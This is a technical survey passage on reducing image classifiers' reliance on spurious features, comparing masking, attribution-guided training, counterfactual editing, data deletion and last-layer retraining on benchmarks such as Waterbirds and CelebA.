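MaskTune's masked images keep their labels even when the labelled object is gone. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, avoid this by not using labels for masked images at all. They start from CLIP, a network pretrained to match pictures with captions, which copes with unfamiliar images better before fine-tuning on a specific task than after it. While fine-tuning it on ImageNet, they train it to represent the masked images as the original CLIP does:

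$$L = \text{CE}\big(g(f(x)), y\big) + \beta\, \big\lVert \hat{f}(\tilde{x}) - f(\tilde{x}) \big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmasked image $x$, where $f$ produces the representation and $g$ the classification. In the second term, $\tilde{x}$ is the masked image, $\hat{f}$ is the original CLIP, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the imitation. They set $\beta$ to 30 and average the squared difference over the entries of the representation.

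The method uses an attribution map to divide the image into object and context patches, masks one group, and fills the gaps with patches from a different image. Refilling matters because the imitation term only has an effect if the two networks would otherwise respond differently. If the mask hides the flowers around a butterfly, both networks can still recognise the butterfly, but new surroundings are more likely to mislead the fine-tuned network, which may have learned to associate flowers with that species. If the mask hides the butterfly, refilling covers more of the traces that an imprecise mask leaves behind.

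The last column gives average accuracy on five other test sets, which include sketches, artworks and objects photographed in unusual places.

| Training | ImageNet | Five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 63.4% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9% | 44.2% |
| Imitation on unmasked images | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Object masked, no refilling | 77.7% | 51.9% |
| Random patches masked and refilled | 77.6% | 52.7% |
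| Context masked and refilled | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Object masked and refilled | 77.5% | 53.1% |

The best version gained 8.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted test sets, but imitation without masks accounted for 7.1 of them. Masking and refilling random patches added another 1.4, and using attribution maps to choose the patches added only 0.4. The maps did locate the objects to some extent, since at one setting the masks covered 65% of the object's area and 39% of the whole image.

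WiSE-FT, a simpler remedy that averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks, reached 52.4%. With a version of CLIP that divides images into smaller patches, the best masking method scored 63.3% and WiSE-FT 63.0%. Xiao, Tang and colleagues note that they refill images without considering what the new patches contain, so they can't guarantee that the new surroundings conflict with the old ones.

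### Training guided by more robust attributions

Attributions can also guide training directly if someone marks which parts of an image are irrelevant. A 2017 method called Right for the Right Reasons adds a penalty whenever the prediction is sensitive to those parts. If $m$ is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for the others, the penalty is

$$\lambda\, \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x) \big\rVert^2$$

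where the gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ measures how much the output would change with a tiny change to each pixel.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that this gradient is unreliable because an imperceptible change to the image can alter it drastically without changing the prediction. A one-pixel example shows how the penalty can fail. Let $s$ be 1 if a blue square is present and 0 if it isn't, and suppose the network's output is $1/(1 + e^{-20(s - 0.5)})$. Adding the square moves the output from almost 0 to almost 1, so the network relies on it completely. But the curve is nearly flat at both values of $s$, so the gradient is only 0.0009 and the penalty is close to zero.

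Their method, R4, penalises the largest gradient anywhere near the training image:

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\rVert$$

Here $\xi$ is a change of size less than $\epsilon$ that affects only the irrelevant pixels. In the example, a search that reaches $s = 0.5$ finds a gradient of 5. If the maximum is $\delta$, changing the irrelevant pixels by less than $\epsilon$ moves the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$, so a small penalty now guarantees that the output barely depends on them within that range.

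Finding the exact maximum is too slow for a deep network, so Ghitu and colleagues use approximations. One tries random changes and takes the worst. Another, Adv-R4, follows the gradient towards a bad case. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 instead calculates an upper limit by tracking the range of values that each layer could produce. This preserves the guarantee, but the limit is always higher than the true maximum. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The decoy datasets contain planted shortcuts.

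| Dataset | ERM | Right for the Right Reasons | Best earlier method | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy digits | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Decoy skin images | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The earlier method in the table combines the plain gradient penalty with a limit on how much the output can change when the irrelevant pixels change. Cert-R4 clearly beats it on the decoy datasets, but on skin lesions the difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. The version with random changes did best on skin lesions, at 78.2%.

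All these methods except ERM need someone to mark which regions are irrelevant, which MaskTune does not determine. Ghitu and colleagues found that marking 20% of the training images can be enough. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that one person took a little over four hours to roughly mark the birds in 287 Waterbirds images. At that rate, marking 20% of the Waterbirds training set would take about 13 hours.

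Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, try to avoid both these annotations and a second round of training. Their network learns masks from the image labels and classifies using only the positions the masks keep, about 25% or 35% of them on Waterbirds. They conjecture that a network limited to so few positions will use the features that generalise best. Aniraj (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, argues that a selector trained only for accuracy can just as well select spurious regions that predict the label, an objection that applies to AIM.

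The results depend heavily on the network. On ordinary Waterbirds, AIM raised the worst-group accuracy of ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network, from 81.6% to as much as 92.7%, but ResNet-50 improved only from 71.1% to 77.3%. In a version where every training bird appeared on a matching background, ConvNeXt-tiny rose from 39.6% to 78.1%, while ResNet-50 went from 41.3% to either 52.2% or 40.1%, depending on which layers were masked.

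Alshami and colleagues also measured the share of attribution that fell on the bird. In most of the ConvNeXt-tiny versions this share rose along with accuracy, but in one it fell from 68.3% to 63.0% while worst-group accuracy rose from 81.6% to 90.7%. A developer judging that version by its attribution maps would have concluded that it relied more on the background.

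## Editing or deleting training data to break the correlation

Masking can hide a shortcut, but it doesn't produce exceptions, which are images where relying on the shortcut gives the wrong label. Developers can create exceptions by editing training images, even if the original data contains none. They can also delete examples that strengthen the correlation, so that exceptions make up a larger share of the remaining data.

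### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each training image just enough to change the model's prediction, then asks a teacher whether the correct label has changed too. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) extended it. Both titles refer to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on cues unrelated to the sums.

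The method starts with a trained classifier, called the student, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each training image, pick a label other than the correct one as the target.
2. Edit the image as little as possible until the student predicts the target.
3. Show the teacher the original and the edited image, and ask whether the true label has changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the edited image to the training set with its original label.
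5. Retrain the student on the enlarged set, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose the student detects smiles, and most smiling faces in its training set carry an opaque watermark while most other faces carry a faint one. The edit to an unsmiling face might turn up the corners of the mouth, which gives a true counterfactual because the person is now smiling. If the edit only darkens the watermark, the result is a false counterfactual. It reveals the shortcut and supplies an example that contradicts it, an unsmiling face with an opaque watermark and the label "not smiling".

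The 2023 version added both true and false counterfactuals to the training set, but the later algorithm adds only the false ones. Adding a smile alone rarely changes the prediction of a student that relies on the watermark, so a true counterfactual will often have a darker watermark as well. The training set already has many smiling faces with opaque watermarks, and this image would be one more.

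Making the edits is the hard part because adjusting pixels directly usually produces an adversarial example, in which barely visible noise changes the prediction but reveals nothing about the shortcut. Bender and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep the edits realistic. They also limit each edit to a few features and make later edits of the same image change different ones, so that one image can expose several shortcuts.

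Ordinary validation accuracy can't show whether the retraining worked if the validation images contain the same shortcut. Bender and colleagues instead edit the validation images and calculate the feedback accuracy, the share of edits that the teacher accepts as true counterfactuals:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{feedback}} = \frac{N_{\text{true}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

The teacher needs to recognise a smile but doesn't need to know about the watermark. A human expert can do this for small datasets. For larger experiments, Bender and colleagues suggest an "oracle", which is a second network trained on data without the shortcut, or an automatic check of whether the edit falls inside a mask of the relevant object.

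### Recombining parts of existing images

Decompose-and-Compose, which joins the core part of one image to the rest of an image from another class, creates exceptions without an image generator or a teacher. The composite of images $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

$$\hat{x} = m_i \odot x_i + (1-m_i)\odot(1-m_j)\odot x_j + (1-m_i)\odot m_j \odot b$$

The mask $m$ is 1 on the part treated as core, and $b$ is the average colour of the current batch. If $x_i$ is a waterbird on water and $x_j$ is a landbird on land, the result is a waterbird on land, with a patch of average colour where the landbird used to be. The new image keeps the label of $x_i$.

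If the mask selects the background instead of the bird, the composite image gets the wrong label. A landbird on water is then labelled "waterbird", which teaches the network the shortcut that the developer wants to remove. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues use only low-loss images, because the network more often attends to irrelevant parts of high-loss ones. When they used every correctly classified image, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.9% to 76.1%, but it barely changed on Waterbirds.

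Even 81.9% is well below the 88.3% they got on CelebA by refitting the last layer on group-balanced data. They point out that blond hair in this dataset also correlates with hair volume. Cutting an image cannot separate hair colour from volume, so recombination works for a spurious background but not for a spurious property of the object itself.

Each run takes little compute because it retrains only the last layer, but the developer has to try up to 10 weights for the composites, six cut-offs for the loss and both assumptions about which part is core. The developer then compares up to 120 combinations on the group-labelled validation images.

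### A comparison on very small datasets

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared CFKD with four other methods on five image datasets.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
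| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast of each hospital's images |
| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

They cut the first four datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images and made two versions of each. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label for 98% of each class, which leaves two minority groups with 8 training and 2 validation images each. In the asymmetric version, one class has the 98-to-2 split and the other is evenly divided, so there is only one minority group. They left Follicles at its natural proportions, with 1,507 images and 93 training images in the smallest group.

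For each version, Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, from scratch with ERM. They then tried to correct it with five methods:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits the last layer on equally many images from each group.
- Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here they applied it to the finished one.
- P-ClArC looks for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that corresponds to the spurious feature. It replaces the activations $a$ with $a - vv^\top a + vv^\top z$, where $z$ is the average for images without the feature, so every image gets the same value along $v$.
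- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty $(\nabla_a f \cdot v)^2$, which is large when a change along $v$ would alter the output. It resembles Right for the Right Reasons, but acts on activations instead of pixels.
- CFKD made four edits of every image in a single round, and then they refitted the last layer.

The table gives the average of the four group accuracies, followed by the accuracy on the worst group. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels. The last row gives the means of the results above it.

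| Version | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
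| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
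| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine versions. Its lead was smaller for worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four versions and RR-ClArC in three. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it didn't change average group accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The edited tissue images looked plausible to them, but judging such images properly takes a specialist.

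The set-up put DFR and group DRO at a disadvantage. DFR normally uses images that the network hasn't trained on, but here it had 32 images from the training set, and in most versions the network already classified all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network still got 18% of them wrong, average group accuracy rose by 10 points. Group DRO had the same problem because it also started from a network that had memorised most of its training data.

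Delzer and Bender used an oracle network, trained on a balanced version of each dataset, as CFKD's teacher. A real developer would not have such a network, and could use it in place of the student if they did. The oracle stood in for a human expert, who would have had to compare 4,000 pairs of images for each dataset version cut to 1,000 images, which is about five and a half hours of work at five seconds a pair. CFKD also needed the most computation of the five methods, since it requires an image generator trained on each dataset.

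Both researchers also have a stake in the result, since Bender was the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD and both worked on the 2025 extension. They didn't test Just Train Twice or MaskTune, so the study doesn't show how CFKD compares with methods that need neither a teacher nor group labels for the training images.

They also repeated the experiments with inferred group labels. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes an attribution map for every image and groups similar maps, on the assumption that images classified by the same cue have similar maps. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions. On CelebA Blond, the clusters followed the colour of the background instead of gender. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images into one of the minority groups, and only 6 of them belonged there.

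| Version | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

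On these five versions, the mean of the average group accuracies fell by 1 to 4 points, depending on the method. These results probably overstate how well the inferred labels work, because automatic clustering almost never succeeded. Delzer and Bender drew most of the clusters by hand on a plot, and they knew which feature they were looking for.

Some results improved with the worse labels. For example, RR-ClArC gained 7 points on symmetric Squares. This is probably because the choice of settings was partly luck. Delzer and Bender chose them by validation accuracy, and with two validation images in a minority group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

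According to Delzer and Bender, the 2023 experiments showed that CFKD can reduce reliance on a shortcut even when the training set has no exceptions to it. This is an advantage that the comparison here doesn't measure, because the other four methods can't be used on such data, at least not when both minority groups are empty.

### Why discarding majority examples can help

Deleting examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size can work well, as in the CelebA experiment that kept only 3.4% of the data. This is surprising because learning theory normally predicts that less data leads to more errors. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains why deleting data can help linear classifiers that separate the training data with the widest possible margin.

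Take a single feature and two classes with the same spread. The widest margin puts the threshold halfway between the two closest points of opposite classes, so the position depends only on the most extreme examples. In a larger sample, the extremes lie further out. If both classes follow a Gaussian distribution, the most extreme of 10,000 examples is typically about 3.7 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.3 for 100 examples. The threshold therefore moves towards the smaller class by

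$$\frac{3.7 - 2.3}{2} = 0.7 \text{ standard deviations}$$

and more of that class ends up on the wrong side. Deleting 9,900 examples from the larger class moves the threshold back to the middle, apart from random variation.

With groups instead of classes, the imbalance tilts the boundary. Let the core feature shift each example by $\pm\mu$ depending on the label, and let the spurious feature shift it by $\pm\psi$ in another direction depending on the attribute. If $M(n)$ is the typical extreme of $n$ examples, and there are $p$ examples in each majority group and $m$ in each minority group, the classifier ends up using the spurious feature when, roughly,

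$$M(p) - M(m) \ge 2\lVert\psi\rVert$$

The most extreme majority examples are then closer to the boundary than any minority example, so the minority groups don't affect the boundary's position. With 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples, the condition holds only if $\lVert\psi\rVert$ is below about 0.7 standard deviations. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a spurious feature that separates the groups widely.

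The benefit of deletion also depends on the distribution having tails. If a feature is spread uniformly over a fixed range, both large and small samples reach almost to the edges of that range, so deleting data does not help.

On real data, Chaudhuri and colleagues kept a trained network's features and refitted the last layer on either all the data or a balanced subset. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were almost as large when they reduced the features to four dimensions, which is closer to the theory's setting. The main Waterbirds feature had tails, but this supports the explanation only weakly because there was no comparison dataset without them.

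### Deleting examples by their estimated influence

Balancing by deletion requires group labels for the training set, and it removes majority examples whether or not they are harmful. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) instead estimate how each training example affects the model's performance on its worst groups, and delete only the examples that hurt it.

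A datamodel predicts how a network would perform if it were trained on a different subset of the data. For a validation example $z$ and a training subset $D$, it approximates the log-odds of the correct label by a sum:

$$f(z; D) \approx \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i(z)$$

The number $\tau_i(z)$ estimates how much training example $i$ helps with $z$, and it is negative if the example does harm. Averaging over the validation examples in group $g$ gives $\tau_i(g)$. D3M then calculates a score for each training example, giving more weight to groups with a high loss $\ell_g$:

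$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\, \tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.1 and 1.5 and get 20% and 80% of the weight. A training image that helps the first group by 0.02 and harms the second by 0.01 has a score of about −0.004. D3M deletes every example with a negative score, so it deletes this image, even though the image would help more than it harms if both groups were weighted equally.

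The table gives worst-group accuracy. CelebA-Age is a version of CelebA in which the label is "old" or "young" and gender is the spurious attribute.

| Method | Group labels | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
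| DFR | Validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Deletion until groups are equal | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

D3M did better than balancing by deletion on all four datasets, and on CelebA-Age it removed 2.4 times fewer examples. Its lead over some other methods is less certain. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice and group DRO scored about 20 points lower in this comparison than in Liu and colleagues' tests, so the experimental set-up may have put them at a disadvantage.

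Auto-D3M replaces the validation group labels with guessed ones. Within each class, it finds the direction in which the vectors $\tau(z)$ vary most and splits the validation examples along it, which separates examples that depend on different training data. The split puts 35% of each class into the lower-performing group. The method works only if the groups of interest depend on different training examples.

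The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Jain and colleagues estimate $\tau$ from 100 networks, each trained on half of the data, which takes about as much computation as 50 ordinary training runs with the same number of epochs. They also need a gradient for every training and validation example. Summing the examples' effects assumes that each is independent of the others, which becomes a stronger assumption as more examples are deleted. In their tests, deleting every example with a negative score removed slightly too many.

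### Keeping a tenth of the data

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* deletes 90% of the training set. The method builds on a known measure of memorisation, an example's average loss over training, which is high for examples that a network has to memorise. On Waterbirds, this loss depends mostly on the background, so the method trains two networks to measure separately how hard each image's spurious and core features are to learn.

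The first network learns the shortcut. After every epoch, each example gets the weight

$$\lambda_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

so an example with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with five times the median has a weight of 0.007. This is the reverse of Just Train Twice, since the exceptions all but disappear from the training. The second network then learns with the first one's log-probabilities added to its own outputs. Where the shortcut already predicts the label, little loss remains, so the second network has to learn whatever the shortcut can't explain.

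The method uses the first network's average loss to identify likely exceptions to the shortcut, and keeps as many of these as fit in the subset. It fills the remaining places with images that follow the shortcut, chosen by the second network's average loss. For larger subsets, it picks those with the easiest core features, because an image with an obvious background and a hard-to-see bird encourages the shortcut most. For small subsets, it samples across all levels of difficulty to preserve variety.

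The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy. All results use class balancing. UrbanCars is a dataset of cars in which the background is the spurious feature.

| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | 10% balanced with true groups | 10% chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 / 98.0 | 62.2 / 96.7 | 92.7 / 93.7 | 91.9 / 92.8 |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 / 76.0 | 1.8 / 24.8 | 71.7 / 87.6 | 83.4 / 91.8 |
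| MetaShift | 73.2 / 87.3 | 66.0 / 81.8 | 70.1 / 81.1 | 79.4 / 85.0 |
| UrbanCars | 66.0 / 83.3 | 51.1 / 76.1 | 84.0 / 86.6 | 84.3 / 86.9 |

The method uses no group labels. It first trains two scoring networks, then trains the final network on a tenth of the data. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by 5 points. The subset size happens to suit this dataset, because 10% of the training set is about 480 images, and the 240 exceptions could fill half of them.

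The coloured digits are a harder test because only 0.5% of them break the correlation, so exceptions can make up at most 5% of the subset. The method still did better than random selection with true group labels, which suggests that the choice among ordinary examples matters too. However, the results for the balanced subset varied by about 14 points between runs.

### When deletion removes useful data

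Many developers train on a subset of their data to save computation, which can accidentally strengthen a shortcut. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang et al., 2025) tested common ways of choosing these subsets, known as coresets, on ten datasets. One widely used score, EL2N, measures the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the correct label, so hard examples score high. The table shows worst-group accuracy after keeping 40% of the data.

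| Dataset | Random | Balanced with true groups | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Keeping the hardest examples beat random selection on six of the ten datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. CelebA reverses the usual pattern, possibly because the experiments balanced the classes in every subset. Only 15% of the photographs show blond people, so a balanced subset of this size has room for all of them, including every blond man. The score then affects only which dark-haired people are kept. The hardest of these probably look almost blond, and training on them could make the network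 less likely to label anyone blond.

Scores based on a pretrained network's representations were safer for choosing a smaller training set to save computation, because they contained little information about which examples broke the shortcut. Dharmasiri and colleagues measured bias as the largest value of $P(a \mid y)/P(a)$, which is 1 when the attribute $a$ and the label $y$ are unrelated. On a version of UrbanCars where nearby objects are the spurious feature, a random 10% of the data had a bias of 1.92. Subsets chosen by one such score had a bias of 1.92 to 1.93, while those chosen by EL2N ranged from 1.54 for the hardest examples to 2.0 for the easiest.

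Less bias did not always make the network more robust, though. When the subset was very small, keeping the hardest examples gave poor worst-group accuracy despite the low bias. The size at which this happened ranged from about 10% of the data on Waterbirds to 40% on MetaShift and CivilComments. Even when Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest ones gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random.

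In Just Train Twice, by contrast, swapping the images in the error set for random ones from the same groups made almost no difference. But Just Train Twice keeps the whole training set, so the network still trains on typical examples of every group. A tiny subset of the hardest images may contain few typical waterbirds, and is also likely to include mislabelled images. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept only 2% or 5% of Waterbirds, leaving out the hardest 3% raised worst-group accuracy, even though it made the subset more biased.

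## Retraining only the final layer on balanced data

A few hundred group-balanced images can be enough to correct a trained network, even though they are too few to train one from scratch. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained every layer of a network from scratch on group-balanced images from the Waterbirds validation set and got a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%. When they instead took an ERM network and refitted only its last layer on such images, they got 93.1%. This method is called deep feature reweighting (DFR), and Delzer and Bender later tested it on very small datasets.

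### How deep feature reweighting works

The final layer of a network gives each number in an image's representation $\phi(x)$ a weight and adds up the results. DFR keeps these numbers, the features, and replaces the weights:

1. Train a network with ERM on the whole training set, without group labels.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and compute $\phi(x)$ for held-out images that have group labels.
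3. Keep all the images from the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each of the others. This is the balanced set $B$.
4. Discard the old final layer and fit a new one on $B$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random samples, ten times in all, and average the weights.

Step 4 is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on the weights:

$$(\hat w, \hat b) = \arg\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(x,y)\in B} \ell\big(w^\top \phi(x) + b,\; y\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

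The penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. This helps on Waterbirds because the balanced set has about 500 images, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%. The penalty's strength $\lambda$ is the only setting that Kirichenko and colleagues tune in the second stage.

A case with two features shows what refitting does. Suppose each feature is +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". The core feature reads the bird and is right 90% of the time. The spurious feature reads the background and matches the label 95% of the time in training. If the two labels are equally common and the features err independently, the loss is lowest when each weight equals the log-odds that its feature is right:

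$$w_c = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.197, \qquad w_s = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.944$$

A clearly visible waterbird on land gets a score of $2.197 - 2.944 = -0.747$, so the classifier calls it a landbird. The background outweighs the core feature whenever the two disagree, so accuracy is 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups. In the balanced set, the background matches the label only half the time, so its best weight is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, while the core weight stays at 2.197. The core feature's share of the total weight rises from 43% to 100%, and every group now has 90% accuracy. Average accuracy at the training proportions falls from 95% to 90%, because the background no longer helps classify images in which the bird is hard to recognise.

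### What ERM features contain

The example assumes that the frozen network has a usable core feature. To check this on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on different versions of the dataset, then tested them on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
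| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that had never seen an exception recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the one trained on balanced backgrounds. A network's output for a whole image was also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The two-feature example adds its features in roughly the same way, and this additivity is why changing the final weights can remove the background's influence.

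These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which might explain why they could recognise birds at all, but a small network trained from scratch on coloured digits gave similar results. Refitting raised its worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4% when 99.5% of the digits had their usual colour, and from 0% to 77.3% when all of them did.

The evidence is weaker for images that pair a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, where Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored the photograph. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, refitting the last layer recovered nearly all the accuracy possible from the photograph. When the digit always matched, refitting worked no better than it did for a network trained only on digits, which then classified the photographs with 61.4% accuracy. In that case, there is little sign that training taught the network anything about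 cars and trucks.

If ERM already learns the core feature, the benefit of group-robust training must lie mostly in the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer raised ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a refitted last layer. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, so their last layers were probably close to optimal already. The comparison covered group DRO and reweighting by group or class, but not Just Train Twice.

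### Results on Waterbirds, CelebA and ImageNet backgrounds

The table gives Kirichenko and colleagues' main results beside the group DRO scores they used for comparison.

| Dataset | ERM worst group | DFR worst group | Group DRO worst group | ERM average | DFR average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
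| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matched group DRO on three of the four datasets and did well in Yang and colleagues' later comparison of methods. DFR was not sensitive to how the first network was trained. For example, one Waterbirds network trained with a strong penalty on its weights had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, and refitting the final layer raised it to 88.0%.

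For ImageNet backgrounds, they took a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and refitted its last layer on images that combine objects and backgrounds at random. They compared it with the same network refitted on the original images. Swapping the background left the prediction unchanged for 92.4% of images, compared with 87.5% for the network refitted on the originals. On images with conflicting backgrounds, 11.2% of predictions matched the background's class, compared with 14.8%. Refitting on a mixture of original and recombined images gave similar results and mostly preserved accuracy on the original images.

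Refitting the last layer reduced reliance on texture less than training the whole network did. A network trained on ImageNet classifies by shape instead of texture in 21.4% of images where the two conflict. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

### The balanced set is a form of supervision

DFR uses group labels only in its second stage, where it trains directly on them. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Just Train Twice uses the validation labels too, but only to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a developer who has such labels should train on them. This is reasonable advice, but training on the labels makes the comparison with Just Train Twice uneven.

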